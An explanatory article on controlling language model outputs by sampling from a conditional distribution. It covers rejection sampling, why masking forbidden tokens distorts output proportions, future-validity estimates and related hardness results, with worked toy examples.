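# Controlling language models by sampling from a conditional distribution: methods and tests

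## What does it mean to control a language model by conditioning it?

A language model is a computer program that takes the start of a text and computes how likely each possible next piece is. Repeatedly drawing the next piece from these probabilities produces whole paragraphs. People who use such models usually want something more specific than likely text, such as a database query that runs, a story with a happy ending, or a batch of biographies of which half are about women. Getting such outputs from an existing model is called controlled generation. Methods include giving instructions in the prompt, training the model further, filtering finished texts, and changing the model's internal activations.

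Controlling a language model by conditioning it means drawing texts from the model's distribution conditioned on a chosen property. The model assigns a probability to every text, and these probabilities determine how probable each text is given that it has the property. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) defines the task this way, and the earliest work it cites for the idea dates from 2001. Under this definition, every output must have the property, and each must occur as often as the conditional distribution specifies. A method can meet the first requirement and still badly miss the second.

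### A distribution over complete texts

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of more than 100,000 entries. One special token marks the end of a text. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) describes generation as a loop that draws a token from these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again, stopping at the end token or at a length limit.

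The probability of a complete text x, made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, is the product of the probabilities at each step. This is the chain rule:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

A toy model answers a question in one of four ways: "Yes." with probability 0.5, "Yes, it is." with 0.3, "No." with 0.15 and "No, it is not." with 0.05. Its first token is "Yes" with probability 0.8. A comma follows "Yes" with probability 0.375, and the rest is certain after the comma. By the chain rule, the probability of "Yes, it is." is 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3.

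Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, accordingly define a language model as a probability distribution over complete texts. For an unfinished text, the same product gives the chance that the complete text will begin that way, such as the 0.8 for "Yes". The definition also requires the model to stop eventually, because if it could go on forever with positive probability, the probabilities of the complete texts would sum to less than one. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, assume that the model stops, and note that forcing the end token after a maximum length makes this assumption true.

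From here on, p(x) stands for the base model, meaning the model before any control, with its prompt and its sampling settings held fixed.

### The conditional distribution

Let C be the set of texts that have the required property. A requirement of this yes-or-no sort is a hard constraint. Conditioning the base model on C means deleting every other text and scaling up the remainder until it sums to one:

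p(x | C) = p(x) · 1[x ∈ C] / Z, where Z is the sum of p(x) over all x in C

The indicator 1[x ∈ C] equals 1 for a permitted text and 0 for a forbidden one. The normalising constant Z is the total probability that the base model assigns to permitted texts, which is the chance that an uncontrolled sample satisfies the constraint. If the toy model's answers must be longer than one word, only "Yes, it is." and "No, it is not." are permitted, so Z = 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35. Their conditional probabilities are 0.3/0.35 ≈ 0.857 and 0.05/0.35 ≈ 0.143.

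Many other distributions also satisfy the constraint. For example, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) observe in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that a model that always produces the same permitted text never breaks the rule. They single out the conditional distribution, which they call the gold model, partly because it keeps the relative probabilities of all permitted texts. Suppose the base model makes "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" 100 times as likely as the same sentence about Africa. If the constraint permits both sentences, the first is still 100 times as likely after conditioning. In the toy case, the ratio between the two long answers is six to one both before and after conditioning.

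Conditioning preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two texts that satisfy the constraint, but the total probability of a group of texts can change. The toy model answered yes 80% of the time before conditioning and 85.7% after, because a larger share of its yes answers than of its no answers were already long. In general, conditioning treats the constraint as evidence, so the probability of anything correlated with it changes too. Making answers longer without changing the balance of yes and no requires a different target distribution.

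Kim and colleagues' other reason is closeness to the base model, which calls for a measure of distance between distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

The divergence is the average, over texts drawn from q, of the logarithm of the ratio of a text's probability under q to its probability under p. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and its value can change if they are swapped. For example, it is infinite if q can produce a text that p cannot. Total variation distance, which is easier to picture, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of texts. It ranges from 0 to 1.

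Now let q be any distribution that produces only permitted texts. On those texts p(x) equals Z times p(x | C), and substituting this into the definition gives

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p(· | C)) − log Z

The term −log Z is the same for every such q. The other term is never negative, and it is zero only when q is the conditional distribution. So the conditional distribution is the closest to the base model of all those that satisfy the constraint, with a divergence of −log Z. For the toy model, that is 1.05 nats, compared with 1.20 for always answering "Yes, it is." and 1.41 for an even split between the two long answers.

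Whether the conditional distribution is the closest to the base model depends on the measure of distance. It is closest in KL divergence with the controlled distribution first. In total variation, every distribution that satisfies the toy constraint is at least 0.65 from the base model, because the base model puts probability 0.65 on forbidden texts. The conditional distribution is at exactly 0.65, but so is the even split. With the KL divergence taken in the other order, every candidate is infinitely far away. The preserved ratios are therefore arguably a more robust reason for choosing the conditional distribution as the target.

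The same identity gives another reason to condition, one that doesn't depend on staying close to the base model. If real text always satisfies the constraint, conditioning brings the model closer to the distribution of real text by exactly −log Z, however good or bad the model was. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) applies this to tokenization. The same characters can often be split into tokens in several ways, and models give some probability to all of them, even though the standard procedure produces only one. Removing the probability on the others can only bring the model closer to real text.

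### Rejection sampling and its price

Rejection sampling is a simple way to sample exactly from the conditional distribution. It draws complete texts from the base model, keeps the permitted ones, and discards the rest. Each draw yields a particular permitted text x with probability p(x) and some permitted text with probability Z, so a kept text is x with probability p(x)/Z. The method needs 1/Z draws on average for each text it keeps, which is 2.86 for the toy model.

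The divergence is −log Z, so the expected number of draws, 1/Z, is its exponential. Doubling the divergence therefore squares the number of draws. Kim and colleagues had Gemma-2B, a small Google model, write 30-token texts and required each to contain the string "amazing". About 0.23% of samples did, or one in 435, so the divergence was about 6.1 nats. In a second task, a model trained on short stories had to continue a gloomy opening so that a sentiment classifier rated the last sentence as highly positive. One draw in 200 succeeded. For structured outputs such as program code, Parys and colleagues report acceptance rates below 1% in many domains.

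Computing Z directly, instead of drawing samples, is not feasible in general. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) shows why with an artificial model. The model writes m random zeros and ones, which assign true or false to the m variables of a logical formula. If those values make the formula true, the model ends the text at once. Otherwise, it writes one more symbol first. Each next-token probability is easy to compute. If the constraint is that the text has exactly m + 1 tokens, counting the end token, then Z is the number of solutions of the formula divided by 2ᵐ. Computing Z therefore amounts to counting the solutions, a problem with no known efficient method. The example shows that Z can be hard to compute even when the next-token probabilities are easy to compute and the constraint is a simple rule about length. It is a constructed worst case,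 so it leaves open how hard Z is to compute for a given model and an everyday constraint.

### From constraints to scores

Many wishes do not divide texts cleanly into permitted and forbidden. Loula and colleagues cover them with potentials, which are functions Φ(x) that give each text a non-negative score. The target becomes

p(x) Φ(x) / Z, where Z is now the sum of p(x) Φ(x) over all texts

A hard constraint is a potential Φ that takes only the values 0 and 1. Other potentials might come from running code on a test case or asking another language model for a critique, and several potentials can be combined by multiplying them. In Bayesian terms, the base model is the prior, the potential is the likelihood and the target is the posterior. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same definition for small language models. The sum Z must be finite,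 and an upper bound on Φ guarantees this. Z is the chance of passing a test only when Φ is a hard constraint.

The most common graded potential is Φ(x) = exp(r(x)/β), where r(x) is a score, often called a reward, and β is a positive number that reduces the score's influence as it grows. Multiplying the base model's probabilities by Φ(x) and rescaling gives an exponential tilt of the base model. Korbak (2024) explains in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that this tilt is the exact optimum of an objective developers often use in training: the average reward minus β times the model's KL divergence from the base model. Without the KL penalty, the optimum puts all probability on the top-scoring text or texts. Korbak calls this distribution collapse and stresses that even a flawless reward would not prevent it. According to Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single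 KL identity*, control theorists had the formula by 2007, and researchers who trained language models largely rediscovered it.

A tilt approaches a hard constraint as its strength grows. *Test-Time Constraint-Aware Diffusion Predictive Control* (2026) proves this for a planning system, and the proof applies directly to text. If the score is a penalty that is zero for permitted outputs, tilting by it at any strength leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, and the chance of a violation falls to zero as the strength grows. In the toy model, a penalty of 1 on one-word answers lowers their share from 65% to 41%, a penalty of 3 lowers it to 8.5%, and a penalty of 5 lowers it to 1.2%. The ratio between the two long answers stays at six to one in every case.

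### A property, a preference or a proportion

A user can want three kinds of control over a model's outputs, and each calls for different mathematics. The user may require every output to have a property, such as being valid code. The user may have a graded preference, such as for helpfulness, where more is better but no threshold separates pass from fail. Or the user may want a certain proportion of outputs to have a property.

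*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) brought proportions into the same framework as properties. Its example is a model whose texts must all be about sports, while half of them mention a female character. Both requirements are written as moment constraints, which fix the average of a feature over all outputs. The sports feature is 1 or 0 for each text, so an average of 1.0 forces every text to comply. An average of 0.5 for the other feature can't be enforced by checking texts one at a time, and Korbak notes that a reward computed text by text cannot easily express it either. One can reward the under-represented kind of text and stop training once the balance looks right, but this doesn't work for several proportions at once. Khalifa and colleagues instead look for the distribution closest to the base model, in KL divergence, that has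 the required averages. This distribution is again an exponential tilt of the base model.

For the toy model the targets come out as follows.

| Answer | Base model | Every answer longer than one word | Penalty of 1 on one-word answers | Half of answers longer than one word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Yes." | 0.500 | 0 | 0.312 | 0.385 |
| "Yes, it is." | 0.300 | 0.857 | 0.509 | 0.429 |
| "No." | 0.150 | 0 | 0.094 | 0.115 |
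| "No, it is not." | 0.050 | 0.143 | 0.085 | 0.071 |

The penalty makes 59% of answers long, but the user doesn't choose that share directly. With the proportion, the user sets the share, and the strength of the tilt (here about 0.62) has to be calculated from it. The proportion also changes the model much less than the hard constraint does, moving it only 0.05 nats compared with 1.05.

A user can turn a graded score into a hard constraint by setting a threshold, as Kim and colleagues did for happy endings. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) does this for factual accuracy. A second language model rates its confidence in each claim in an answer, and the answer is permitted if the product of the ratings reaches the threshold.

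### Why an instruction is a different kind of condition

Practitioners also say that a model is "conditioned on its prompt", which is literally true. The prompt is a fixed beginning, and conditioning on it is exact and requires no extra computation, because the program simply starts generating from there. But this only conditions on the text beginning with certain words. Someone who adds "make it end happily" to a prompt has conditioned the model on the presence of that instruction, and whether the ending is happy still depends on how the model has learned to respond to such instructions. Pachet and Roy contrast conditioning on a beginning with requests that concern the whole text, such as a line of exactly twelve syllables, which models often miss by one syllable.

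Kim and colleagues measured how prompting differs from conditioning by prompting Gemma-2B to use the word "amazing" and discarding every output that lacked it. The prompt greatly increased the share of outputs that contained the word, without any training, but the resulting distribution was still far from the conditional one. The word appeared mostly near the beginning of the prompted texts, whereas it was spread fairly evenly through samples from the true conditional distribution. The prompted texts also resembled each other more, scoring 0.193 on a measure of four-token sequences shared across samples, compared with 0.057 for the true conditional distribution. Similarly, stories prompted to have happy endings turned cheerful too early.

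*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that chat-style models can accurately describe a distribution when asked once, but collapse to a single output when called repeatedly to sample from it.

### What the formulation assumes

Staying close to the base model is useful only if the base model is good. Khalifa and colleagues argue for closeness because training on reward alone often produced text that scored well but read badly. In open-ended writing, which has no reference answers, the original model is the only standard for fluency. But conditioning also preserves the base model's mistakes, because it keeps the relative probabilities of the texts that the constraint permits. If the base model makes a false sentence 100 times as likely as a true one and the constraint permits both, the false sentence is still 100 times as likely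 after conditioning. Korbak lists offensive language, leaked private data, falsehoods and social bias among the things that models pick up from internet text. A constraint against one of these removes the others only to the extent that they occur in the same texts.

The base model must also give permitted texts some probability. If Z is zero, the conditional distribution does not exist, and if Z is tiny, nobody can sample from it in practice. Emmenegger and colleagues ran into this problem when they used accuracy cut-offs so strict that almost no answer to some prompts could pass. They mixed a small fixed chance of declining to answer into the base model and counted declining as permitted, so Z could never fall below that chance.

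Finally, there must be a way to check or score the property. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the checker's verdict, so a poor checker will let undesirable texts through. This problem is worse when the property is rare. Suppose one sample in 435 has the property, and a checker recognises all of these but also wrongly passes 1% of the rest. Then about four in five of the accepted texts lack the property, even if the sampler is perfect. For this reason, Emmenegger and colleagues compare their scorer's ratings with the true errors on a separate set of prompts, and set the cut-off so that the average error stays below a limit they chose in advance.

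## Why does masking forbidden tokens sample the wrong distribution?

Rejection sampling discards every text that breaks the rule, which can be nearly all of them when the format is strict. Most software for structured output avoids this waste by masking, also known as locally constrained decoding. Before drawing each token, the program removes the tokens that would make a valid text impossible and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Every text completed this way satisfies the constraint. However, the valid texts usually come out in different proportions from those of the conditional distribution, because masking does not weight each token by how likely the base model is to complete the text validly after it.

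### How software finds the valid tokens

A constraint on form is often a regular expression, which is a compact pattern for strings. In *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, Willard and Louf (2023) explain how their open-source library, Outlines, enforces such a constraint by converting the pattern into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves between them as it reads characters. A string matches the pattern if reading it leaves the automaton in an accepting state. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) calls a state live if some further characters lead from it to an accepting state. A token is valid if reading its characters leaves the automaton in a live state.

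Willard and Louf illustrate this with a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, only "A" is invalid. If the model draws ".2", the number has used its one decimal point, so only "42" and "1" are valid next. If it draws "1" instead, all four numerical tokens stay valid. Testing every token of a real vocabulary at every step would be slow, so Outlines does the tests in advance and stores a list of valid tokens for each state. During generation, it just looks up the list for the current state.

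Regular expressions can't describe structures that nest to any depth. JSON, a common text format for data, allows lists inside lists, and every closing bracket must match an opening one. Such a format needs a context-free grammar, whose rules can refer to one another and to themselves. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) tracks these rules with a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack to record the unfinished rules. The stack can grow without limit, so no table can cover every possible stack. But for most tokens, validity depends only on the top of the stack, so XGrammar computes and stores it in advance. The exceptions are tokens that finish the current rule and continue into the one around it. With the JSON grammar and the 128,000-token vocabulary of Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model, there were 1,134 exceptions, and further preprocessing cut them to 120. *XGrammar-2* (2026)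 combines stored results with a different parsing method, because the number of pushdown states can grow exponentially for some grammars.

Another complication is that tokens do not line up with the units of a grammar, as *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* points out. For example, one token may close both a quotation and a list.

Whatever the software uses to track the prefix, the last step is the same. It sets the model's score for each invalid token to minus infinity, which makes the token's probability zero. If s is the text so far and m(s) is the total base probability of the valid next tokens, the masked probability of a valid token v is

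q(v | s) = p(v | s) / m(s)

The guarantee covers finished texts only. If a length limit cuts the text off halfway through a record, the output is still invalid.

Dong and colleagues note that masking preserves the relative probabilities of the valid tokens. This is true within a single step, but not of complete texts, because the divisions accumulate:

q(x) = p(x) / (m₁ · m₂ · … · mₙ)

Here m₁ to mₙ are the values of m at each step of writing x. The conditional distribution divides p(x) by the same number, Z, for every valid text, while masking divides it by the product of m₁ to mₙ, which differs from text to text. *Constrained Decoding is Posterior Inference* (Geng, 2024) also derives this result. Texts gain the most when the mask removed a lot of probability at the steps that produced them.

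### Seventeen strings

The error is easy to compute in a small example. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a grammar that permits 17 strings: 00000 and the 16 five-digit binary strings that start with 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines this grammar with a base model that writes five digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.

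Each of the 32 possible strings then has probability 1/32, so Z is 17/32 and the conditional distribution gives each valid string probability 1/17. With masking, the first digit is still 0 or 1 with equal probability, because a valid string can start with either. After a 1, the mask removes nothing because every continuation is valid, so each of the 16 strings that start with 1 has probability 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32. After a 0, the mask removes the digit 1 at each of the four remaining steps, so 00000 has probability 1/2. Masking therefore makes 00000 sixteen times as likely as any other valid string, although all 17 were equally likely under the base model. The total variation distance between the masked and conditional distributions is 1/2 − 1/17, or about 0.44.

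The extra probability comes from the 15 invalid strings that start with 0, which together have 15/32 of the base probability. Rejection sampling would discard such a string and start again, which spreads this probability over all 17 valid strings. Masking keeps the first 0 once it is sampled, so all of this probability goes to 00000.

Park and colleagues observed the same effect in a real model. They asked Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct for a binary string ending in 1, and about 90% of its answers ended in 1. When they enforced the 17-string grammar by masking, only 30% did. The model started with 0 about as often as with 1, and every string that started with 0 had to become 00000. In their illustration of the model's probabilities, the chance of stopping after exactly five zeros is one in 100 million. Masking raises it to 1, because the grammar allows nothing else at that point.

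### The exact next-token rule

Masking leaves out future validity, the probability h(s) that the base model, continuing from a prefix s, produces a text that meets the constraint. After a first digit of 0, the only valid continuation is four more zeros, which has probability 1/16, so h(0) = 1/16. After a 1, every continuation is valid, so h(1) = 1. Multiplying each digit's base probability by its future validity and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the correct distribution for the first digit.

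| First digit | Base probability | Future validity | Product | Rescaled product | Masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 16/32 | 16/17 | 1/2 |

The string 00000 now has probability 1/17. The other 16 strings share 16/17 equally, so they have 1/17 each as well.

The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem. Given the prefix s, the probability that the next token is v and that the finished text is valid is p(v | s) · h(sv), where sv is the prefix with v added. The probability that the finished text is valid, whatever the next token, is h(s). Dividing the first by the second gives

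p(v | s, C) = p(v | s) · h(sv) / h(s)

The denominator h(s) is the sum of p(v | s) · h(sv) over all tokens v, so dividing by it only makes the probabilities sum to 1. Multiplying the rule's probabilities over all the steps of a valid text x gives the probability of sampling x. Each h in a numerator cancels the h in the next denominator, which leaves p(x) times the last h divided by the first. The last h is 1 because the finished text is valid, and the first is Z, the future validity of an empty prefix. The rule therefore samples x with probability p(x)/Z, which is the correct conditional probability.

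Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, identify this rule as a Doob transform, a standard way to condition a random process on a later event. They call h the survival probability, and Park and colleagues call it expected future grammaticality. Park and colleagues point out that masking amounts to replacing h with 1 wherever it is greater than zero. Masking therefore treats a prefix with a one-in-a-billion chance of a valid ending the same as a prefix that is certain to have one.

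### When masking is exact

If all the valid next tokens have the same future validity, it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, and masking gives the exact conditional probabilities for that step. Alpay and Senturk prove that if future validity differs between valid tokens, masking gives the wrong probabilities for that step. Masking samples the conditional distribution exactly if the valid next tokens have equal future validity at every prefix the decoder can reach.

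The condition requires only that future validities be equal, so masking can be exact even when they are low. Suppose the uniform five-digit model must produce an even number of ones. Half of all strings are invalid, but every prefix has a future validity of exactly 1/2 until the last digit, which the mask forces to whichever value makes the count even. Masking is exact in this case, and also for any rule that only fixes a text's opening tokens.

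Most constraints on wording do not meet the condition. Geng considers a ban on the word "the". Masking removes the word whenever it would come next, but by then the text may have already begun a phrase such as "at the same time as", which is hard to finish without it. In the conditional distribution, the model is less likely to start such a phrase, because it rarely finishes one without the forbidden word.

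Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, give a formula for the size of the error at one step:

KL(conditional ‖ masked) = average of log [h(sv) / h̄(s)]

The average is over next tokens v drawn from the conditional distribution, and h̄(s) is the average future validity of next tokens drawn by masking. In the binary example, h̄ is the average of 1/16 and 1, which is 17/32. The ratio h/h̄ is therefore 2/17 for a first digit of 0 and 32/17 for a 1, and the divergence is

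(1/17) log(2/17) + (16/17) log(32/17) ≈ −0.126 + 0.595 ≈ 0.47 nats

The later steps add nothing to the divergence, because after a 1 every digit has a future validity of 1, and after a 0 only one digit is valid. So the divergence for complete strings is also 0.47 nats.

Alpay and Senturk show that the divergence in the other order, with the masked distribution first, is at most the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest future validity among the valid tokens. In the example, the bound is log 16, or 2.77 nats, and the actual divergence is 0.75 nats. The bound is loose, but it implies that masking is nearly exact when the valid tokens have nearly the same future validity.

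### Why software does not compute future validity exactly

Computing future validity can be far harder than building a mask, because it requires adding up the probabilities of all of a prefix's valid completions, while a mask requires only deciding whether at least one exists. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, proved such a gap in difficulty for logical formulas. A Horn formula consists of rules such as "if A and B then C". An algorithm can determine whether any assignment of true and false satisfies it in time proportional to its length, but counting the satisfying assignments is intractable. For most of the restricted classes of formula that Roth studied, even approximating the count is intractable.

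This difficulty is called #P-hardness (#P is pronounced "sharp P"). A fast method for a #P-hard problem would give a fast way to count the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. No such method is known, and finding one would prove that P = NP.

Nie and colleagues show that computing future validity exactly is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, even when the language model just draws each of n symbols uniformly from an alphabet of k. The future validity of a first symbol y is then the number of valid strings of length n that start with y, divided by kⁿ⁻¹. Multiplying by kⁿ⁻¹ and summing over all first symbols gives the total number of valid strings of length n, which is known to be #P-hard to compute. The difficulty comes from ambiguous grammars, which can derive the same string in more than one way, so counting derivations overcounts the strings. If each string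 has only one derivation, a program can count the strings quickly.

Even when the grammar is unambiguous, a real language model makes exact conditioning difficult. In Pachet and Roy's construction, the constraint is only a fixed length, and all the difficulty comes from the model. They conclude that exact conditioning is feasible when a bounded number of states can summarise both the constraint and the model. A program can then work backwards from the end of the text, storing the future validity of each combination of states. However, a large language model's next-token probabilities depend on the whole prefix. Two prefixes that leave the automaton in the same state can therefore have different future validity, so a table indexed by state is not enough.

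*Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2024) cites Roth's result for the claim that conditioning a language model is intractable, even when the only condition is that the text ends with the word "dog". Roth's theorem is about formulas, and it applies to language models only because a model's next-token probabilities can encode a formula, as in Pachet and Roy's construction. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) notes that if a model chose each word independently, finding the probability that the last word is "dog" would take a single lookup.

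Masking can be badly wrong even when the exact correction takes little computation. Nie and colleagues consider strings of 30 binary digits with at most 15 ones, and a base model that generates each digit independently, with probability 0.7 of a 1. There are about 614 million valid strings, but the future validity of a prefix depends only on its length and how many ones it contains. This gives 496 states, and computing the future validity for all of them takes about a millisecond. Under masking, the first digit is 1 with probability 0.7, compared with 0.482 in the conditional distribution. Masked samples tend to reach the limit of 15 ones early, after which every remaining digit must be zero. The total variation distance between the masked and conditional distributions is 0.909.

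These hardness results concern worst cases, so good estimates may still be possible for a particular model and grammar. Özgü and colleagues train a small model to predict future validity. Park and colleagues refine their estimates using earlier samples, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that Park and colleagues' method can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge.

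### How large the distortion is

Measuring exactly how far masking is from the conditional distribution requires knowing that distribution. Nie and colleagues therefore chose languages small enough to list every valid string, and computed the probability that Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, assigns to each. Five of the languages are sets of short JSON records.

| Fields in the record | Valid strings | Total variation | Example of the distortion |
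| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | 3 | 0.188 | "error": 27% with masking, 8% in the conditional distribution |
| Type and value | 4 | 0.421 | type "b": 43.8% with masking, 1.7% in the conditional distribution |
| Action and target | 18 | 0.174 | probability shifts between targets |
| Method and path | 24 | 0.681 | masking favours the "api" path, the conditional distribution "metrics" |
| Flag and code | 2,000 | 0.244 | "true" with code 000: 12.1% with masking, 1.0% in the conditional distribution |

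When Nie and colleagues reworded the prompts for the four smaller languages, the distance averaged 0.405 and was never below 0.119. Weighting each token by its exact future validity reduced the distance to zero in every case, apart from rounding error.

Masked answers are not necessarily worse. Each language contains only one exact spelling of each record, so a text with an extra space or an extra field is invalid. Suppose the model often adds an explanatory message after "error" but rarely after the other values. Then "error" has a low future validity, and conditioning on the format makes it less likely, even though the model's estimate of the actual status has not changed. A user who wants to know how probable an error is might prefer the masked probability.

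The bracket language is a more extreme case. It consists of the 988 balanced strings of one type of bracket, including the empty string, that are at most 16 characters long and nested at most three deep. The total variation distance between masking and the conditional distribution was 0.996 in a test with 5,000 samples, and a later exact calculation gave 0.99995, where 1 is the maximum. The distance is this large because Qwen3-8B without constraints almost never writes a valid bracket string (Z is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ in the exact calculation), and when it does, it nearly always stops at once. The empty string therefore has more than 99.99999% of the conditional probability, which would make the conditional distribution useless to someone who wanted brackets. Masking nearly always writes some brackets, and the distance implies that it returns the empty string only about once in 20,000 samples.

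Nie and colleagues also tested the bracket language with toy models that finish valid strings far more often. The distance averaged 0.32 over ten randomly generated models. For a toy model with a distance of 0.418, masking produced strings averaging 5.85 characters, compared with 2.77 in the conditional distribution.

Speculative decoding speeds up generation without changing these results. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them under a rule that reproduces the large model's distribution exactly. If the software masks both models, the rule reproduces the large model's masked distribution instead. Nie and colleagues compared samples with this prediction in 33 combinations of model and grammar, and the total variation distance never exceeded 0.007.

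Özgü and colleagues measured the distortion on grammars closer to practical use, with Mistral-7B-Instruct as the base model. On 14 grammars from a program-synthesis benchmark, the KL divergence of the conditional distribution from the distribution that masking samples ranged from 0.006 to 0.522 nats, and was below 0.1 for half of them. On four database-query tasks, it ranged from 0.06 to 0.418 nats. For comparison, the divergence in the binary example is 0.47 nats.

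These figures could be too low. Özgü and colleagues drew 1,000 texts from the base model, kept the valid ones, and compared the two distributions on those texts only. If masking often produces a valid text that the base model almost never writes, as happened with Mixtral and 00000, that text is unlikely to be among the 1,000 and so would be left out of the comparison.

### When the distortion is harmless

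Masking samples from nearly the right distribution when uncontrolled samples rarely break the constraint. It divides p(x) by numbers that are at most 1, so each valid text keeps at least its base probability. The conditional distribution gives the text probability p(x)/Z, so masking can underweight it by at most p(x)/Z − p(x). Summed over all valid texts, these differences equal 1 − Z, the probability that an uncontrolled sample breaks the constraint. The total variation distance between masking and the conditional distribution is therefore at most 1 − Z. In the binary example, the bound is 0.47 and the actual distance is 0.44.

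So if a clear prompt already makes a model write valid JSON 99% of the time, masking the remaining errors moves the output distribution at most 0.01 from the prompted model's conditional distribution. Nie and colleagues likewise found only small gaps for a permissive pattern, one or more a's followed by one or more b's, for which the models already put most of their probability on valid continuations. The bound allows large distortions when the model rarely follows the format unaided, which is also when users most need a mask. Even then, the distortion can be small if the allowed tokens at each step are about equally likely to lead to a valid output. Users can estimate Z from a few thousand unconstrained samples before relying on the proportions of the masked outputs.

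## How can a decoder estimate whether a partial text will satisfy the constraint?

The exact next-token rule multiplies each token's base probability by its future validity, which a program usually cannot compute. Masking uses 1 wherever a valid ending exists. A decoder can do better with an estimate of future validity, written ĥ. It then draws the token v after the prefix s with probability proportional to

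p(v | s) · ĥ(sv)

Errors in the estimates distort the output only if they differ from one candidate token to another. If every estimate at some step is double its correct value, the factor of two cancels when the program rescales the products.

### Classifiers for unfinished texts

A program can learn the estimate from labelled examples. FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier on unfinished texts, each labelled by whether the complete text had the desired attribute. NADO (Meng and colleagues, 2022) also trains a network to estimate whether the finished text will satisfy the constraint. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* that both methods multiply the base model's probabilities by their estimates, as described above.

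GeDi, from Krause and colleagues, takes an indirect route. It trains a small language model that can write text either with an attribute a or without it, and that therefore gives any prefix a probability in each case. Bayes' theorem converts these into the probability that the text has the attribute:

P(a | sv) = P(sv | a) P(a) / [P(sv | a) P(a) + P(sv | not a) P(not a)]

DExperts (Liu and colleagues, 2021) also compares desirable and undesirable text, but it does not compute this probability. It uses an "expert" model p₊ trained on text with the attribute and an "anti-expert" p₋ trained on text without it, and draws tokens in proportion to

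p(v | s) · [p₊(v | s) / p₋(v | s)]^α

where α sets the strength of the control. Suppose α is 1, and the two models are exactly the base model conditioned on having and on lacking the attribute. The ratio is then proportional to the odds, h(sv) / (1 − h(sv)), whereas Bayes' theorem calls for h(sv) itself. If one token leads to the attribute with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.5, conditioning favours the first token by a factor of 1.8, and DExperts favours it by a factor of 9. The two rules nearly agree only when the attribute is unlikely after every token, because small odds are almost equal to the probabilities.

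Trained classifiers rarely output exactly zero, so they cannot guarantee that a constraint holds. They also need examples of the property, which are scarce when the property is rare. If one sample in 435 has the property, as with the word "amazing" earlier, 10,000 samples contain about 23 positive cases. Each new attribute also requires new training, which takes five hours for GeDi according to *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025).

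### Summing over the futures of a simpler model

Adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations is intractable for a large language model but fast for some simpler models. GeLaTo, a system built by Zhang, Dang and colleagues, therefore uses a simpler model to estimate whether a partial text will satisfy the constraint, and uses the base model for everything else. GeLaTo handles only keyword constraints, but its successor, Ctrl-G, handles any constraint that a finite automaton can check (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024, *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*).

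The surrogate is a hidden Markov model (HMM) with a fixed number of hidden states. At each position, it moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state, then draws a token with probabilities that depend only on the new state. Ctrl-G samples many texts from the base model and fits the HMM to them by maximum likelihood. This process, called distillation, minimises the KL divergence of the base model from the HMM. Distillation doesn't involve any constraint, so Ctrl-G can reuse the same HMM for every later constraint.

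Next, the user writes the constraint as an automaton. An automaton that checks whether a text contains the phrase "gets cold" needs only three states. It starts in state A, moves to B when it reads "gets", and moves from B to C if "cold" comes next. It then stays in C, the accepting state, whatever follows. Standard algorithms build such automata from phrases and combine them with "and", "or" and "not".

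The remaining step is to compute the probability that the HMM's text will satisfy the automaton. Let B(k, z, a) be this probability when k tokens are left, the HMM is in state z and the automaton is in state a. With no tokens left, B(0, z, a) is 1 if a is an accepting state and 0 otherwise. For larger k, the program works backwards:

B(k, z, a) = Σ P(z′ | z) · P(v | z′) · B(k − 1, z′, a′)

The sum runs over every next hidden state z′ and every next token v, and a′ is the automaton's state after reading v. The chance of success with k tokens left is the average, over the HMM's possible next steps, of the chance of success with k − 1 left. The program fills in this table once, before generation starts. For an automaton with m transitions and an HMM with H hidden states, generating n tokens takes time proportional to n · m · H².

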